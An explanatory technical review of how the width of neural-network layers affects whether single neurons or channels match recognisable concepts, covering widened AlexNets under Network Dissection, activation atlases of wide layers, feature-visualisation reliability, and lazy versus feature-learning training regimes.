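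The other evidence for single neurons comes from language models, so it applies only indirectly to convolutional channels. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in one such model have one main job, if positive and negative activations are counted separately. In work at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*) found that neurons added two unrelated concepts to a model's output at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. This test is narrower than asking what activates a neuron, because a neuron can have a single output but unrelated triggers. One of their neurons adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*) found that neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders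 do. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*) also describe neurons as sparse and predictable, but a pseudonymous researcher, inneratom-ai (2026, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*), points out that the group's sparsity figures come from one model. In tests of 23 models, inneratom-ai found that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but more neurons in total. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

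## AlexNet with three times as many channels

Bau and colleagues widened AlexNet and counted the detectors with Network Dissection, a more direct way to study width than comparing architectures. They called the experiment preliminary. They noted that researchers had explored width less than depth, partly because extra channels need much more computation and improve accuracy only slightly.

### The widened networks

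Bau and colleagues removed AlexNet's fully connected layers and tripled its last convolutional layer, conv5, from 256 to 768 channels. In place of the removed layers they put *global average pooling* (GAP), which reduces each channel's activation map to its average value. The output layer then calculates a score for each class c directly from these averages:

s_c = Σₖ w_{c,k} · āₖ + b_c

Here āₖ is the average activation of channel k, w_{c,k} is its weight for class c, and b_c is a constant. If a bed channel has an average activation of 0.5 and a weight of 2 for "bedroom", it adds 1 to the bedroom score.

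The researchers called this network AlexNet-GAP-Wide. In the longer version of the study, Zhou and colleagues added AlexNet-GAP-WideAll, which also has three times as many channels in conv2, conv3 and conv4.

| | Standard AlexNet | GAP-Wide | GAP-WideAll |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 96 | 96 | 96 |
| conv2 | 256 | 256 | 768 |
| conv3 | 384 | 384 | 1,152 |
| conv4 | 384 | 384 | 1,152 |
| conv5 | 256 | 768 | 768 |
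| Accuracy compared with standard | – | About 0.5 points lower | About 0.5 points higher |

Among the networks trained on Places365, GAP-Wide had many more unique detectors in conv5 than the standard network, and GAP-WideAll had more throughout its convolutional layers. Accuracy hardly changed, so the extra detectors did not come from much better scene recognition.

The team also tried 1,024 and 2,048 channels in conv5, but the number of unique concepts was not significantly higher than with 768. They give no counts or statistical test for these two versions, so there may still have been a small increase.

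### Counts and shares

Bau and colleagues published the results for GAP-Wide as bar charts without printed numbers. The axes end at 120 unique concepts and 400 detector channels, so the wide conv5 has at most that many of each. The true figures are probably close to these limits, since charts usually end just above their tallest bar. The table compares the limits with published counts for standard AlexNets.

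| conv5 layer | Channels | Unique concepts | Detector channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, Places205, all concepts | 256 | 61 (24%) | 99 (39%) |
| Standard, Places365, objects only | 256 | 40 (16%) | 81 (32%) |
| GAP-Wide, Places365, all concepts | 768 | At most 120 (16%) | At most 400 (52%) |

The first row comes from *99/256 units covering 61 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, a results page by the researchers' laboratory, MIT CSAIL. The second comes from *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations*, a set of slides by Zhou, Bau and colleagues.

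The number of unique concepts rose, but it must have fallen relative to the number of channels. In the standard Places365 network, object concepts alone equal 15.6% of the channel count, and the layer also detects other concepts, such as textures and scenes. The wide layer would have needed more than 120 concepts to match that ratio.

The share of channels that are detectors may not have fallen. The wide layer would need 297 detector channels to match the Places205 network's 39%, which is well within the range of the chart. If it had about that many, a random channel from the wide layer would be as likely to match a concept as one from the narrow layer, but more likely to share that concept with another channel.

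The number of detector channels and the number of concepts they cover can differ greatly even when width stays the same. Early in the training of the Places205 network, 88 of the 256 channels were already detectors, according to MIT CSAIL's *88/256 units covering 29 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04*, but they covered only 29 concepts. Ten of the channels matched grass and nine matched sky. By the end of training, the number of detector channels had risen by only 11, but the number of concepts had more than doubled.

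### The same contrast between AlexNet and ResNet

Counts for different architectures show a similar pattern. In *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, Zhou, Bau and Torralba counted object detectors in the last convolutional layers of AlexNet (256 channels) and ResNet-152 (2,048 channels). The percentages below are shares of each layer's channels.

| Network and training images | Object concepts | Channels that detect objects | Channels per concept |
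|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, Places | 40 (16%) | 81 (32%) | 2.0 |
| ResNet-152, Places | 84 (4%) | 774 (38%) | 9.2 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 21 (8%) | 49 (19%) | 2.3 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet | 75 (4%) | 858 (42%) | 11.4 |

When both networks are trained on Places images, ResNet has eight times as many channels as AlexNet and nearly ten times as many object detectors, but those detectors cover only about twice as many concepts. ResNet therefore looks more interpretable than AlexNet by the number of concepts or the share of channels that are detectors, but less interpretable by the number of concepts per channel. When Zhou and colleagues counted concepts of every kind, VGG, which has a quarter of ResNet's channels, had the most concepts per channel. They acknowledged that their preferred measure, the number of unique detectors, might favour large networks.

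A few concepts account for much of the repetition. Zhou and colleagues found that dogs had the most detectors in both AlexNet and ResNet when the networks were trained on ImageNet. When they were trained on Places, water had the most in AlexNet and aeroplanes in ResNet.

Zhou and colleagues report that channels with the same object label in one network can respond to visibly different versions of that kind of object. In ResNet, the number of detectors for an object was almost unrelated to how closely they matched it on average (correlation 0.08). Counting unique concepts treats channels with the same label as one, so it misses any finer distinctions that a wide layer makes within a concept.

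### What could have raised the count

GAP-Wide differs from standard AlexNet in its final layers as well as its width, and either change could have produced more detectors in conv5. Without the fully connected layers, the network has no non-linear steps after conv5, so it has to tell scenes apart using a weighted sum of that layer's channels. This may lead more channels to respond to recognisable parts of scenes.

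Removing the fully connected layers also removes their dropout. In a standard AlexNet, removing only the dropout produced more texture detectors but fewer object detectors, so the effect on the total number of detectors is hard to predict. The comparison lacks a control network with average pooling and the original 256 channels. The project page of Bau and colleagues lists two pooling networks, both under "Wide Architectures".

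GAP-WideAll has the same pooling as GAP-Wide, but Zhou and colleagues report more detectors throughout its convolutional layers. For GAP-Wide, they report an increase only in conv5, the one layer they had widened. Pooling alone therefore probably does not explain GAP-WideAll's increases in conv2, conv3 and conv4. This makes it more likely that width also contributed to the rise in conv5, though it does not show by how much.

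Differences between training runs are a less likely explanation. The researchers don't report training the wide networks more than once, but when they repeated the training of the standard Places205 network, the numbers of detectors were similar.

Width can also raise the count without making channels any better at matching concepts, simply because there are more of them. Suppose 39% of a layer's channels are detectors at every width, and each detector is equally likely to match any of 100 concepts. With n detectors, the expected number of different concepts is

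100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ)

because each detector has a 99% chance of missing any particular concept.

| Channels | Detectors | Expected number of unique concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 100 | 63 |
| 768 | 300 | 95 |
| 1,024 | 399 | 98 |
| 2,048 | 799 | 100 |

In this calculation, the count rises greatly from 256 to 768 channels and changes very little after that, although the channels are no more selective in the wide layers than in the narrow one. Real concepts are not equally likely to have detectors, so the count would probably level off more slowly. The calculation assumes a total of 100 concepts, so it does not explain why there should be a limit.

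The fixed threshold has a similar effect, because a wider layer has more chances to pass any threshold. In the standard Places205 network, six channels matched trees, with IoU scores of 0.04 to 0.06, close to the threshold of 0.04. If a concept's best channel in a narrow layer scores 0.035, a layer with three times as many channels may well have one that scores above 0.04.

Some channels might even pass the threshold without being aligned with a concept by training. MIT CSAIL's *49/384 units covering 17 concepts with IoU ≥ 0.04* gives the results for a fully rotated conv4, in which about 13% of the channels passed. At the same rate, about 65 of the 512 extra channels in the wide conv5 would count as detectors.

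Chance matches would probably add few new concepts. The 49 rotated channels that counted as detectors covered only 17 concepts, and at least 11 of those channels matched the same texture, a grid. Random rotation also removed 80% of the unique detectors in conv5. Chance matches could therefore explain part of the increase in detector channels, but they are a poor explanation for a large increase in unique concepts.

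The simplest explanation for the rise is that training turned many of the extra channels into detectors, some of which happened to match concepts that the narrow layer had missed. The experiment is not evidence that widening makes a typical channel easier to understand.

The totals also do not show which concepts persisted. If the narrow layer matched 70 concepts and the wide one 110, the wide layer might have kept all 70 and added 40, or lost 20 and added 60. To find out, researchers would have to compare the lists of concepts. Ideally, they would also compare lists from repeated training runs at the same width, because some concepts may appear in one run but not another.

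### Why the count levelled off

Bau and colleagues suggest two explanations for the plateau. AlexNet may have a limited capacity to separate the factors that make up an image, or only a limited number of distinct concepts may help it classify scenes. Pooling is an unlikely cause because the 768-channel network already used it.

A simple shortage of labels is also an unlikely explanation. The 768-channel layer matched at most 120 of Broden's 1,197 concepts. ResNet trained on Places365 had the most unique detectors in the chart that compares architectures, which extends to 350, so it very probably matched well over 120 concepts from the same list.

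The layer could still learn finer distinctions without increasing the number of unique concepts that Network Dissection counts. If additional channels learned to tell table lamps from floor lamps, the method might label them all "lamp", or leave them unlabelled if they were too specific to pass the threshold.

The number of detector channels at widths of 1,024 and 2,048 would help to separate these possibilities, but the researchers report only what happened to unique concepts. If detector channels kept increasing in proportion to width, the new channels would mostly repeat or subdivide known concepts. If their number also levelled off, most of the new channels would match nothing in Broden. If the number of unique concepts stayed at or below 120, it would be at most 12% of the number of channels at a width of 1,024 and 6% at 2,048.

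ResNet's results also suggest that the task alone does not set the limit. ResNet learned the same scene categories as the wide AlexNets but apparently developed detectors for many more concepts, so scene classification does not prevent a network from learning them. The task might still limit AlexNet if some concepts are useful only to a network that can combine them in more complex ways.

AlexNet's limited capacity therefore seems the better of the two explanations. The 2,048-channel AlexNet has as many channels in its last convolutional layer as ResNet-152, so the width of that layer cannot explain ResNet's lead. The limit may lie in the earlier layers, since every conv5 channel computes its response from the same 384 conv4 channels. Widening conv5 to 2,048 channels in GAP-WideAll, where conv4 has 1,152, would test this. If the number of unique concepts then rose well above the number at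 768 channels, the narrow earlier layers would be the likely cause of the plateau. Otherwise, the more likely causes would be AlexNet's shallow depth or the way Network Dissection counts concepts.

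## Wide networks whose single neurons show no recognisable image

Bau and colleagues found more concept detectors after they tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. In *Wider Networks Learn Better Features*, however, Gilboa and Gur-Ari (2019) widened a different kind of layer about a hundredfold and found that images optimised to activate one neuron were recognisable in narrow layers but not in wide ones. Images optimised for certain combinations of neurons remained recognisable, and the wide layers seemed to separate more kinds of input than the narrow ones.

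Gilboa and Gur-Ari's networks had four convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. The last layer gave one score per class, and they studied the layer before it, the *penultimate layer*.

### How an activation atlas is built

A layer's activation space has infinitely many directions, so a researcher who wants to look beyond single units has to choose which ones to study. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019) introduced the *activation atlas*, which uses directions that real images produce. Gilboa and Gur-Ari built theirs in five steps.

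1. They ran the whole training set, about 50,000 images, through the network and recorded the list of activations for each image.
2. They reduced each list to a point on a flat map with UMAP, an algorithm that tries to keep similar lists close together.
3. They laid a grid of 15 by 15 cells over the map and averaged the activation lists in each cell. They then *whitened* the averages, which means rescaling them so that the directions with the most variation do not dominate.
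4. For each cell, they optimised an image until the activations it produced pointed in the same direction as the cell's average.
5. They put each image in its cell.

In the original work, an atlas of a middle layer of InceptionV1 had animal heads in one corner. Fur appeared below them, followed by legs and feet, and then bare ground, which gradually turned into beaches and water.

The optimiser in step 4 looks for the image x with the highest score

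(h(x) · v) × max(0.1, cos(h(x), v))⁴

where h(x) is the list of activations for the image, v is the target direction, and cos is their cosine similarity. (The paper's own formula asks for the lowest score, apparently by mistake, since the original method maximises it.) Suppose a layer has two neurons and the target is (0.7, 0.7). An image with activations (8, 0) has the larger product, 5.6, but its cosine similarity is only about 0.7, so its score is 5.6 × 0.25 = 1.4. An image with activations (3, 3) points exactly in the target direction and scores 4.2. The score therefore favours the right mixture of neurons over sheer strength.

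To visualise one neuron, Gilboa and Gur-Ari kept the same procedure but replaced the cell's average with a list with a 1 for that neuron and 0 for all the others. They chose the neurons at random.

### Narrow and wide layers compared

Gilboa and Gur-Ari compared one narrow and one wide network on each of three sets of images.

| Images | Neurons in the penultimate layer | Test accuracy | Distinctions visible only in the wide layer |
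|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 20 and 2,048 | 99.0% for both | Closed and open 4s, 2s with a loop, 7s with a crossbar |
| Translated MNIST | 20 and 2,048 | 96.0% and 96.8% | How far the digit has moved sideways |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 64 and 2,048 | 83% and 82% | Colours of cars, horses facing left or right |

On MNIST, both networks separated the ten digits into clusters. In the wide network, some clusters contained smaller ones. For example, one smaller cluster held 4s whose top strokes meet in a triangle, and the atlas images for that area showed the same shape. The narrow network's atlas had no such divisions.

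Translated MNIST makes this easier to see. Gilboa and Gur-Ari took 1,785 digits and shifted each one sideways by every amount from 0 to 27 pixels, wrapping whatever left one edge of the picture around to the other. A shift of 28 pixels would return the digit to its starting point, so the positions form a loop. On the wide network's map, the images of a digit formed a ring, and an image's place on the ring matched its shift. The narrow network's map did not show the shift clearly.

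For CIFAR-10, the researchers widened all the convolutional layers as well as the penultimate one. They also set the learning rate, the size of each training step, to 1 divided by the width, so the wide network learned in steps 32 times smaller. Either change could have contributed to the difference. The two experiments on digits are easier to interpret because the researchers changed only the penultimate layer and kept the learning rate at 0.01.

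In all three comparisons, single neurons gave more recognisable images in the narrow network than in the wide one. On MNIST, the narrow network's single-neuron images were about as easy to interpret as the atlas, while the wide network's did not resemble digits.

Gilboa and Gur-Ari also made two control atlases. The atlas of an untrained network had no clusters by class and no interpretable images, so the recognisable images in the other atlases depend on training. The atlas made directly from MNIST's pixels grouped the digits, but less cleanly, and had no smaller clusters for features such as closed 4s.

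### The case for dispersal

Gilboa and Gur-Ari conclude that wide layers spread information over all their neurons, so each neuron holds a smaller part of it. They add that activations in wide layers are not sparse, so many neurons are active at once. On this account, widening a layer disperses concepts. For example, if a signal of strength 1 is spread evenly, each neuron's share is 0.22 (1/√20) in a layer of 20 neurons and 0.02 (1/√2,048) in a layer of 2,048.

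Gilboa and Gur-Ari saw no sign that a small group of neurons in the wide layer still behaved like those in the narrow one. They had considered this possible because other researchers had found that a network can lose most of its weights with little effect on accuracy.

However, a random sample of neurons could easily have missed a small group of recognisable ones. Suppose the wide MNIST layer contained 20 neurons as recognisable as the 20 in the narrow layer. They would make up less than 1% of the wide layer, and a random sample of 50 neurons would include none of them about 61% of the time. To rule out such a group, the researchers would have had to examine most of the layer. The lack of sparsity doesn't rule it out either, since a few neurons could be selective while the other 2,000 are not.

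The comparison between single neurons and atlas cells is also uneven. A cell's direction is an average of activations from real images, so some realistic images are bound to roughly produce it, but there may be no realistic image that activates only one neuron. A fairer comparison would have included random directions, as in Network Dissection's rotation test, to show whether the wide layer's neurons are still any more interpretable than random directions.

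The optimiser's score may make this problem worse in wide layers. For a single neuron, the cosine similarity is high only if the other neurons have low activations. For it to reach 0.5 in a layer of 20, the root mean square activation of the other 19 neurons must be at most about 40% of the chosen neuron's activation. In a layer of 2,048, it must be less than 4%. Suppressing so many neurons could produce a strange image even if the chosen neuron responds to something simple. Gilboa and Gur-Ari did not repeat the test with a score based on the neuron's activation alone.

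The narrow layers are also unusual. The MNIST layer has 20 neurons for ten digits, and the next layer receives only those 20 values to identify the digit. Training therefore favours neurons that each carry a lot of information about the class. The wide layer has about 205 neurons per class, so each one can carry much less. The neurons in the narrow layer may be recognisable because there are so few of them just before the output, which would make them a poor guide to ordinary layers. AlexNet's last convolutional layer, by comparison, already had 256 channels before Bau and colleagues widened it.

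The researchers judged by eye how recognisable the images were, without a score or outside raters. They published images for only two widths in each comparison, so the results do not show whether neurons become unrecognisable gradually or at a particular width.

Activation atlases of two slightly different models are also hard to compare, according to *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, and their appearance can depend heavily on the mapping algorithm's settings and the grid size. A coarse grid can hide a feature by averaging it with its neighbours. The ring-shaped clusters are more convincing than small differences between atlas images because they match a property the researchers put into the data.

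### When a visualisation fails

An optimised image can be unrecognisable because the neuron has no describable response or because the method failed to show it. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, provide evidence that the method often fails. They visualised the output units of several ImageNet networks. Training makes each of these units respond to one class, such as zebras, so it certainly has a describable response. They then used CLIP, which matches pictures with text, to identify the class from the picture.

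| Pictures given to CLIP | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 69.1% | 70.6% |
| Images from a standard 2017 method | 6.7% | 4.9% |
| Images from VITAL | 66.6% | 58.7% |

The 2017 method comes from *Feature Visualization*, as do the image-optimisation techniques used in activation atlases. CLIP could not name the class from the method's images for more than nine in ten units known to represent one. Görgün and colleagues also note that older methods tend to give less interpretable images as networks get larger. If that applies to width, neurons in a wide layer could produce less recognisable images even if they were just as selective.

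VITAL adjusts a picture until its activations in earlier layers are distributed similarly to those from real images that activate the unit, rather than simply maximising the unit's activation. In one study, 58 people rated its pictures of hidden neurons as closer to the neurons' top image patches than an established competitor's pictures were. VITAL has an advantage in such tests because it uses real images as a guide. Its pictures could look natural even if a neuron responds to several unrelated things.

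A recognisable optimised image can also mislead, if the network processes it differently from the photographs it is supposed to explain. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested for this in *Don't trust your eyes*. They generated optimised images for the output units of InceptionV1, ran them back through the network, and compared the activations in each layer with those from photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The optimised images scored close to 0 for roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and the similarity rose only in the last third.

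More generally, Geirhos and colleagues proved that units with the same most and least activating images, and the same responses to them, can respond completely differently to any other image. Without strong assumptions about a unit, someone who knows only those images and responses can't be sure of predicting even whether its response to a new image will be closer to its maximum or its minimum. The researchers also built networks whose visualisations showed arbitrary pictures, such as the Mona Lisa, while their accuracy barely changed.

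They recommend using feature visualisations to explore a network rather than to confirm claims about it, and always alongside other evidence such as real images. Gilboa and Gur-Ari's pictures are a good reason to suspect that wide layers have fewer recognisable neurons, but they cannot establish it. An obvious next step would be to look at the real images that activate each neuron most. A researcher could also measure how well each neuron's activation predicts a digit's class, style or shift, and count the neurons that pass the same threshold at each width.

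### Accuracy on a new task

The claim that wide layers contain more information is easier to test than the claim about single neurons. Gilboa and Gur-Ari trained networks of different widths on one task, froze every layer except the last, and trained a new last layer on a second task. Since the new layer can only take weighted sums of the penultimate layer's activations, its accuracy measures how well such sums can predict the correct answers on the second task.

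In the first experiment, networks learned to tell how far a digit had been shifted, and the new task was to name the digit. In the second, convolutional networks learned to sort CIFAR-100 photographs into three broad groups (aquatic mammals, fish and flowers), and the new task was to identify the 15 specific classes within them, such as beavers and dolphins. In both experiments, wider networks were more accurate on the new task, while accuracy on the original task was essentially the same at every width. The results are averages over five training runs.

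In their first experiment, Gilboa and Gur-Ari changed depth along with width to keep the number of parameters roughly constant. The narrowest networks had 20 hidden layers of 250 neurons, and the widest had a single layer of 2,000. The narrow networks' poor results could therefore be due to their depth, because information about a digit's identity may be lost over 20 layers when the task requires only its position. Accuracy rose steeply up to a width of 784, the number of pixels in the image, and slowly after that. At 784, the features were about as useful as the raw pixels, so the narrower networks had made digits harder to identify than in the original image. The second experiment is a better test because it varied only the width of the penultimate layer.

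Another weakness of both experiments is that a wider layer gives the new classifier more inputs, which can help even if the network has learned nothing. *Fast, Simple and Accurate Handwritten Digit Classification* (McDonnell, Tissera and colleagues, 2015) lists results for networks with one hidden layer whose incoming weights are random and never trained, so only the output weights are fitted to the data. The error on MNIST was 6.05% with 1,000 hidden units and 2.75% with 7,840. These figures come from different studies, but a variant whose hidden weights are random mixtures of training images improved similarly, from 3.55% with 1,000 units to 1.52% with 7,000.

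*Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2020) reports that even giving a linear classifier two copies of the same features raised its accuracy, possibly because the copies changed how training proceeded. Gilboa and Gur-Ari could have checked for such effects by training the new last layer on untrained networks of each width. Any extra benefit of width in the trained networks would then have come from what those networks had learned.

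Duzgun, Jelassi and Li (2024), in *How does overparameterization affect features?*, dealt with the number of inputs by combining many narrow networks. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, both at full width and with every layer narrowed by the same factor. They joined the last hidden layers of enough narrow networks to match the wide network's parameter count. At one eighth of the width, that takes about 64 networks, which together have about eight times as many features as the wide network. Even so, a linear classifier trained on the combined features was less accurate than one trained on the wide network's features. This held for all networks less than half as wide as the original.

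Duzgun and colleagues also measured how well weighted sums of one network's features could reproduce another's. The narrow networks could not fully reproduce the wide network's features, and adding the missing part improved their accuracy. The wide network could not fully reproduce the features of very narrow networks either, but adding the missing part did not improve its accuracy. Wide networks therefore seem to learn something useful that narrow ones miss, although the study tested accuracy only on the original task.

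None of this requires dispersal. Duzgun and colleagues built an artificial task in which each input contains five signals, each either positive or negative. The label depends on the first two signals and on the product of the other three:

label = sign(s₁ + s₂ + s₃ · s₄ · s₅)

A network that detects only s₁ and s₂ can be right 75% of the time, and the other three signals help only if it detects all three. A combination of 300 networks with 100 first-layer neurons each reached 74%, while one network with 30,000 reached 100%. In the wide network, individual neurons came to match single signals almost perfectly, including signals the narrower networks had missed. The researchers chose the starting weights to produce this effect, so the experiment shows only that widening can give missing concepts their own neurons.

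Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, also found independent evidence that layers keep distinctions their task doesn't need. They merged CIFAR-10's ten classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as aeroplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the pairs. The activations in its last hidden layer formed five tight clusters, each containing two smaller ones. Yang and colleagues used the smaller clusters to reconstruct the ten original classes without their labels. A linear classifier trained on the result was over 93% accurate, about the same as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes. They did not vary the network's width. Their result makes the hidden structure in Gilboa and Gur-Ari's wide layers more believable, but suggests that a network of ordinary width can have such structure too.

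Widening a network may not keep improving its performance on new tasks. *Statistical mechanics of transfer learning in fully-connected networks in the proportional limit* (2024) finds that learning one task first stops helping with another as networks approach infinite width under *lazy training*, in which units barely change from their random starting state. Some narrower networks that made use of the first task did better than the infinitely wide one. However, infinitely wide networks don't have to be trained lazily. *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025) sets how much a network's features change during training separately from its width.

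Gilboa and Gur-Ari expect an atlas of a network in the lazy regime to show nothing recognisable, like an atlas of an untrained network. Their atlases for 2,048 neurons contained many digits, cars and horses, so those networks had evidently learned features.

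## How the learning rate and initial weights decide what units learn in wide networks

Single neurons in Gilboa and Gur-Ari's wide layers may have looked unrecognisable because they had barely changed during training. A wide network can fit its training data either while its units stay close to their initial random filters or by changing every unit a great deal. Which happens depends on the size of the initial weights and on how the learning rate changes with width. An experiment that varies width without controlling these two settings may also measure their effects.

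### One training step in a layer of n units

Consider a network with one hidden layer of n units and a single output:

f(x) = s · Σᵢ aᵢ φ(wᵢ · x)

Here wᵢ is the vector of incoming weights of unit i, φ is the ReLU, aᵢ is the unit's output weight, and s is a fixed number that stops the sum from growing with n. The weights start as random numbers with a typical size of 1.

Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the learning rate η and to the weight's effect on the error. The incoming weights of unit i change by

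Δwᵢ = −η · e · s · aᵢ · φ′(wᵢ · x) · x

where e is the rate at which the error changes with the output, and φ′ is 1 if the unit is active and 0 if it is not. Only η and s depend on the number of units, so the movement is proportional to η × s.

If the network divides the sum by √n and keeps the learning rate constant, the movement shrinks as 1/√n. If it divides the sum by n and raises the learning rate in proportion to n, the two factors cancel, so the movement does not shrink.

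The output changes by the same amount in both cases. Each unit's contribution changes by s times its movement, or η × s², which is a constant divided by n, so the n changes add up to a constant.

For example, suppose the input is 1, each aᵢ is 1 or −1, half the units are active, and e is −1 because the output is too low. The learning rate is 0.1 in the first case and 0.1 × n in the second.

| | n = 64 | n = 2,048 |
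|---|---|---|
| Movement of an active unit's weight, sum divided by √n | 0.0125 | 0.0022 |
| Movement of an active unit's weight, sum divided by n | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Increase in the output, either case | 0.05 | 0.05 |

With division by √n, each active unit moves about 5.7 times less in the wider layer, since √(2,048/64) ≈ 5.7.

This calculation covers one step and holds the output weights fixed. Yang and Hu (2020) show in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks* that the units' activations change at the same two rates after any number of steps that does not grow with n.

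### Lazy training

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, define *lazy training* as training in which a network behaves throughout like its linear approximation around the starting weights. They show that it results from how the model is scaled and does not require a wide network. Multiplying the output by a large constant can make almost any model lazy, provided its output starts near zero. Large initial weights can have the same effect.

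In one experiment, networks with only 20 hidden units were trained to imitate a network with three. The units' weights turned towards the smaller network's three directions when the initial weights were small, but hardly moved when they were large, although the network still fitted the training data almost perfectly. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, repeated this with 200 units and changed only a multiplier on the output. The units' weights gathered around the three directions with a multiplier of 0.1, but barely moved with one of 30.

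These are toy problems with two-dimensional inputs, but they show that when a layer has far more units than it needs, many of them can come to match the same few features, so the layer does not have to spread each feature thinly over all its units.

Under lazy training, the units of a very wide layer stay close to the random filters they started as. Each unit responds most strongly to images that happen to fit its random pattern, so there is little reason to expect a unit that detects lamps.

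Lazy training also makes convolutional networks much less accurate. Chizat and colleagues trained widened networks on CIFAR-10 both normally and lazily, multiplying the output by ten million to make the training lazy.

| Network | Channels compared with the original | Ordinary training | Lazy training |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 8 times as many | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | 7 times as many | 91.0% | 56.7% |

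They confirmed that the lazy networks' units were active for the same inputs after training as before. The ordinary networks were much more accurate, which suggests that they were far from lazy, despite their width.

### What can still change in a lazy layer

Gilboa and Gur-Ari point out that a lazy layer can still learn in a few directions. The last layer of a classifier with k classes uses only k weighted sums of the activations before it. These sums may change substantially even if the activations as a whole hardly change.

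Suppose each of 2,048 activations starts with a typical size of 1 and training changes it by 0.022, or 1/√2,048. As a vector, the starting activations have a length of about 45, and the change has a length of 1. The projection of the activations onto the output weights, each 1 or −1, is their weighted sum divided by √2,048. The starting activations are unrelated to the output weights, so their contributions mostly cancel and the projection typically has a size of about 1. But training pushes each activation in the direction that helps the output, so the changes add up to 2,048 × 0.022 / 45 ≈ 1. The projection therefore changes by about as much as its starting size, although each unit's activation changes by only about 2%.

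Gilboa and Gur-Ari suggest that recognisable features might be encoded in this projection, and that an activation atlas made from projected activations might show them. The features could also occupy more than k directions, because the last layer's weights change during training. They left these ideas for future work. If the ideas are right, lazy training would be an extreme case of dispersal, in which a concept could be read from the layer but not from any one unit.

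### Infinitely wide networks that learn features

Yang and Hu extended the analysis to deep networks, considering rules that scale the initial weights, the multipliers and the learning rate as powers of the width n. They proved that if training neither diverges nor leaves the output unchanged, an infinitely wide network either learns features or trains lazily in the linear sense, but not both. Their proof assumes the activation function is tanh or a smooth version of the ReLU.

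The usual setup, *standard parametrisation*, starts each layer with random weights whose typical size is 1 divided by the square root of the number of inputs, and uses one learning rate for the whole network. Yang and Hu showed that the output grows without bound as the width n increases unless the learning rate falls at least as fast as 1/n. With a learning rate that falls as 1/n, the infinitely wide network is lazy.

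They proposed an alternative, *maximal update parametrisation* or μP, which lets every layer change as much as possible without making training unstable. In a network with one hidden layer, it amounts to dividing the sum by n. They tested it on Word2Vec, a method that learns a list of numbers for each word from text. In the lazy limit, the lists for American cities and states were essentially random. With feature learning, the lists for cities separated from those for states, more clearly at infinite width than with 64 units.

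According to Simon and colleagues, researchers now widely accept that infinitely wide networks can learn features. However, in the experiment with cities and states, the two groups separated along combinations of units, so the result is not evidence that any single unit represents "city".

### Networks that agree across widths

If μP keeps feature learning constant, networks of different widths should learn similar things. Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues tested this in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023). They trained versions of ResNet-18, widened by adding channels to every layer, on ImageNet and on CIFAR-5M, a collection of 5 million images similar to CIFAR-10's. They also trained transformer language models of different widths.

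The table shows the width at which further widening made little difference to the training error.

| Data | Network | Approximate width | Amount of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5M | ResNet-18 | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 512 | Four passes, with heavily altered images |
| Wikitext-103 (text) | Transformer | 4,000 | One pass |

As width increased, the networks' average errors converged, and so did their scores for individual test examples. In the CIFAR-5M networks, the distribution of values across the units of a hidden layer also converged, as did the layer's *feature kernel*, which records how similar its activations are for each pair of images. Both had changed during training, so the networks did not agree merely because they had stayed near their random starting state.

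The effect of width depended on the choice of scaling. Vyas and colleagues trained a four-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 with μP and with a scaling that leads to lazy training, adjusted so that the two matched exactly at a width of 128. Wider networks learned more slowly and performed worse under the lazy scaling, but learned slightly faster under μP.

Narrow and wide networks agreed less on harder tasks and with longer training. On ImageNet and text, narrow networks at first performed as well as wide ones, then did worse. Averaging the outputs of many narrow networks improved performance, but not to the level of one wide network. Duzgun and colleagues found much the same with combined features.

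Training repeatedly on the same images also caused differences between networks of different widths. With 200,000 CIFAR-5M images, even the widest networks still differed in their errors on the training images, although their performance on new images converged. With 50,000 images, half mislabelled, performance on new images also varied considerably with width, and some averages of narrower networks beat averages of wider ones. This limits how far the results apply to earlier width experiments such as Gilboa and Gur-Ari's, which trained networks on 50,000 CIFAR-10 images for 100 passes.

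### Why agreement does not mean that units can be named

Two layers can have identical feature kernels even if one has clean detectors and the other has none. For example, a local code might represent a dog as (1, 0) and a lamp as (0, 1), while a distributed code represents them as (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71). Both codes have the same feature kernel, because in each the similarity between two dogs is 1 and the similarity between a dog and a lamp is 0. Rotating a layer leaves its feature kernel unchanged, but in Bau and colleagues' experiment it removed 80% of the unique detectors.

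The distribution of values across units depends on the unit axes, but it doesn't show which concepts the units encode. For example, it may show that 5% of units respond strongly to a picture of a lamp, but not whether those units respond to other lamps or to unrelated things.

*Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) uses another measure of the whole layer, based on how well its activations separate the classes. This measure can track how much a network has learned, but it cannot show whether single units separate the classes, because a direction across many units can do so as well as a single unit can.

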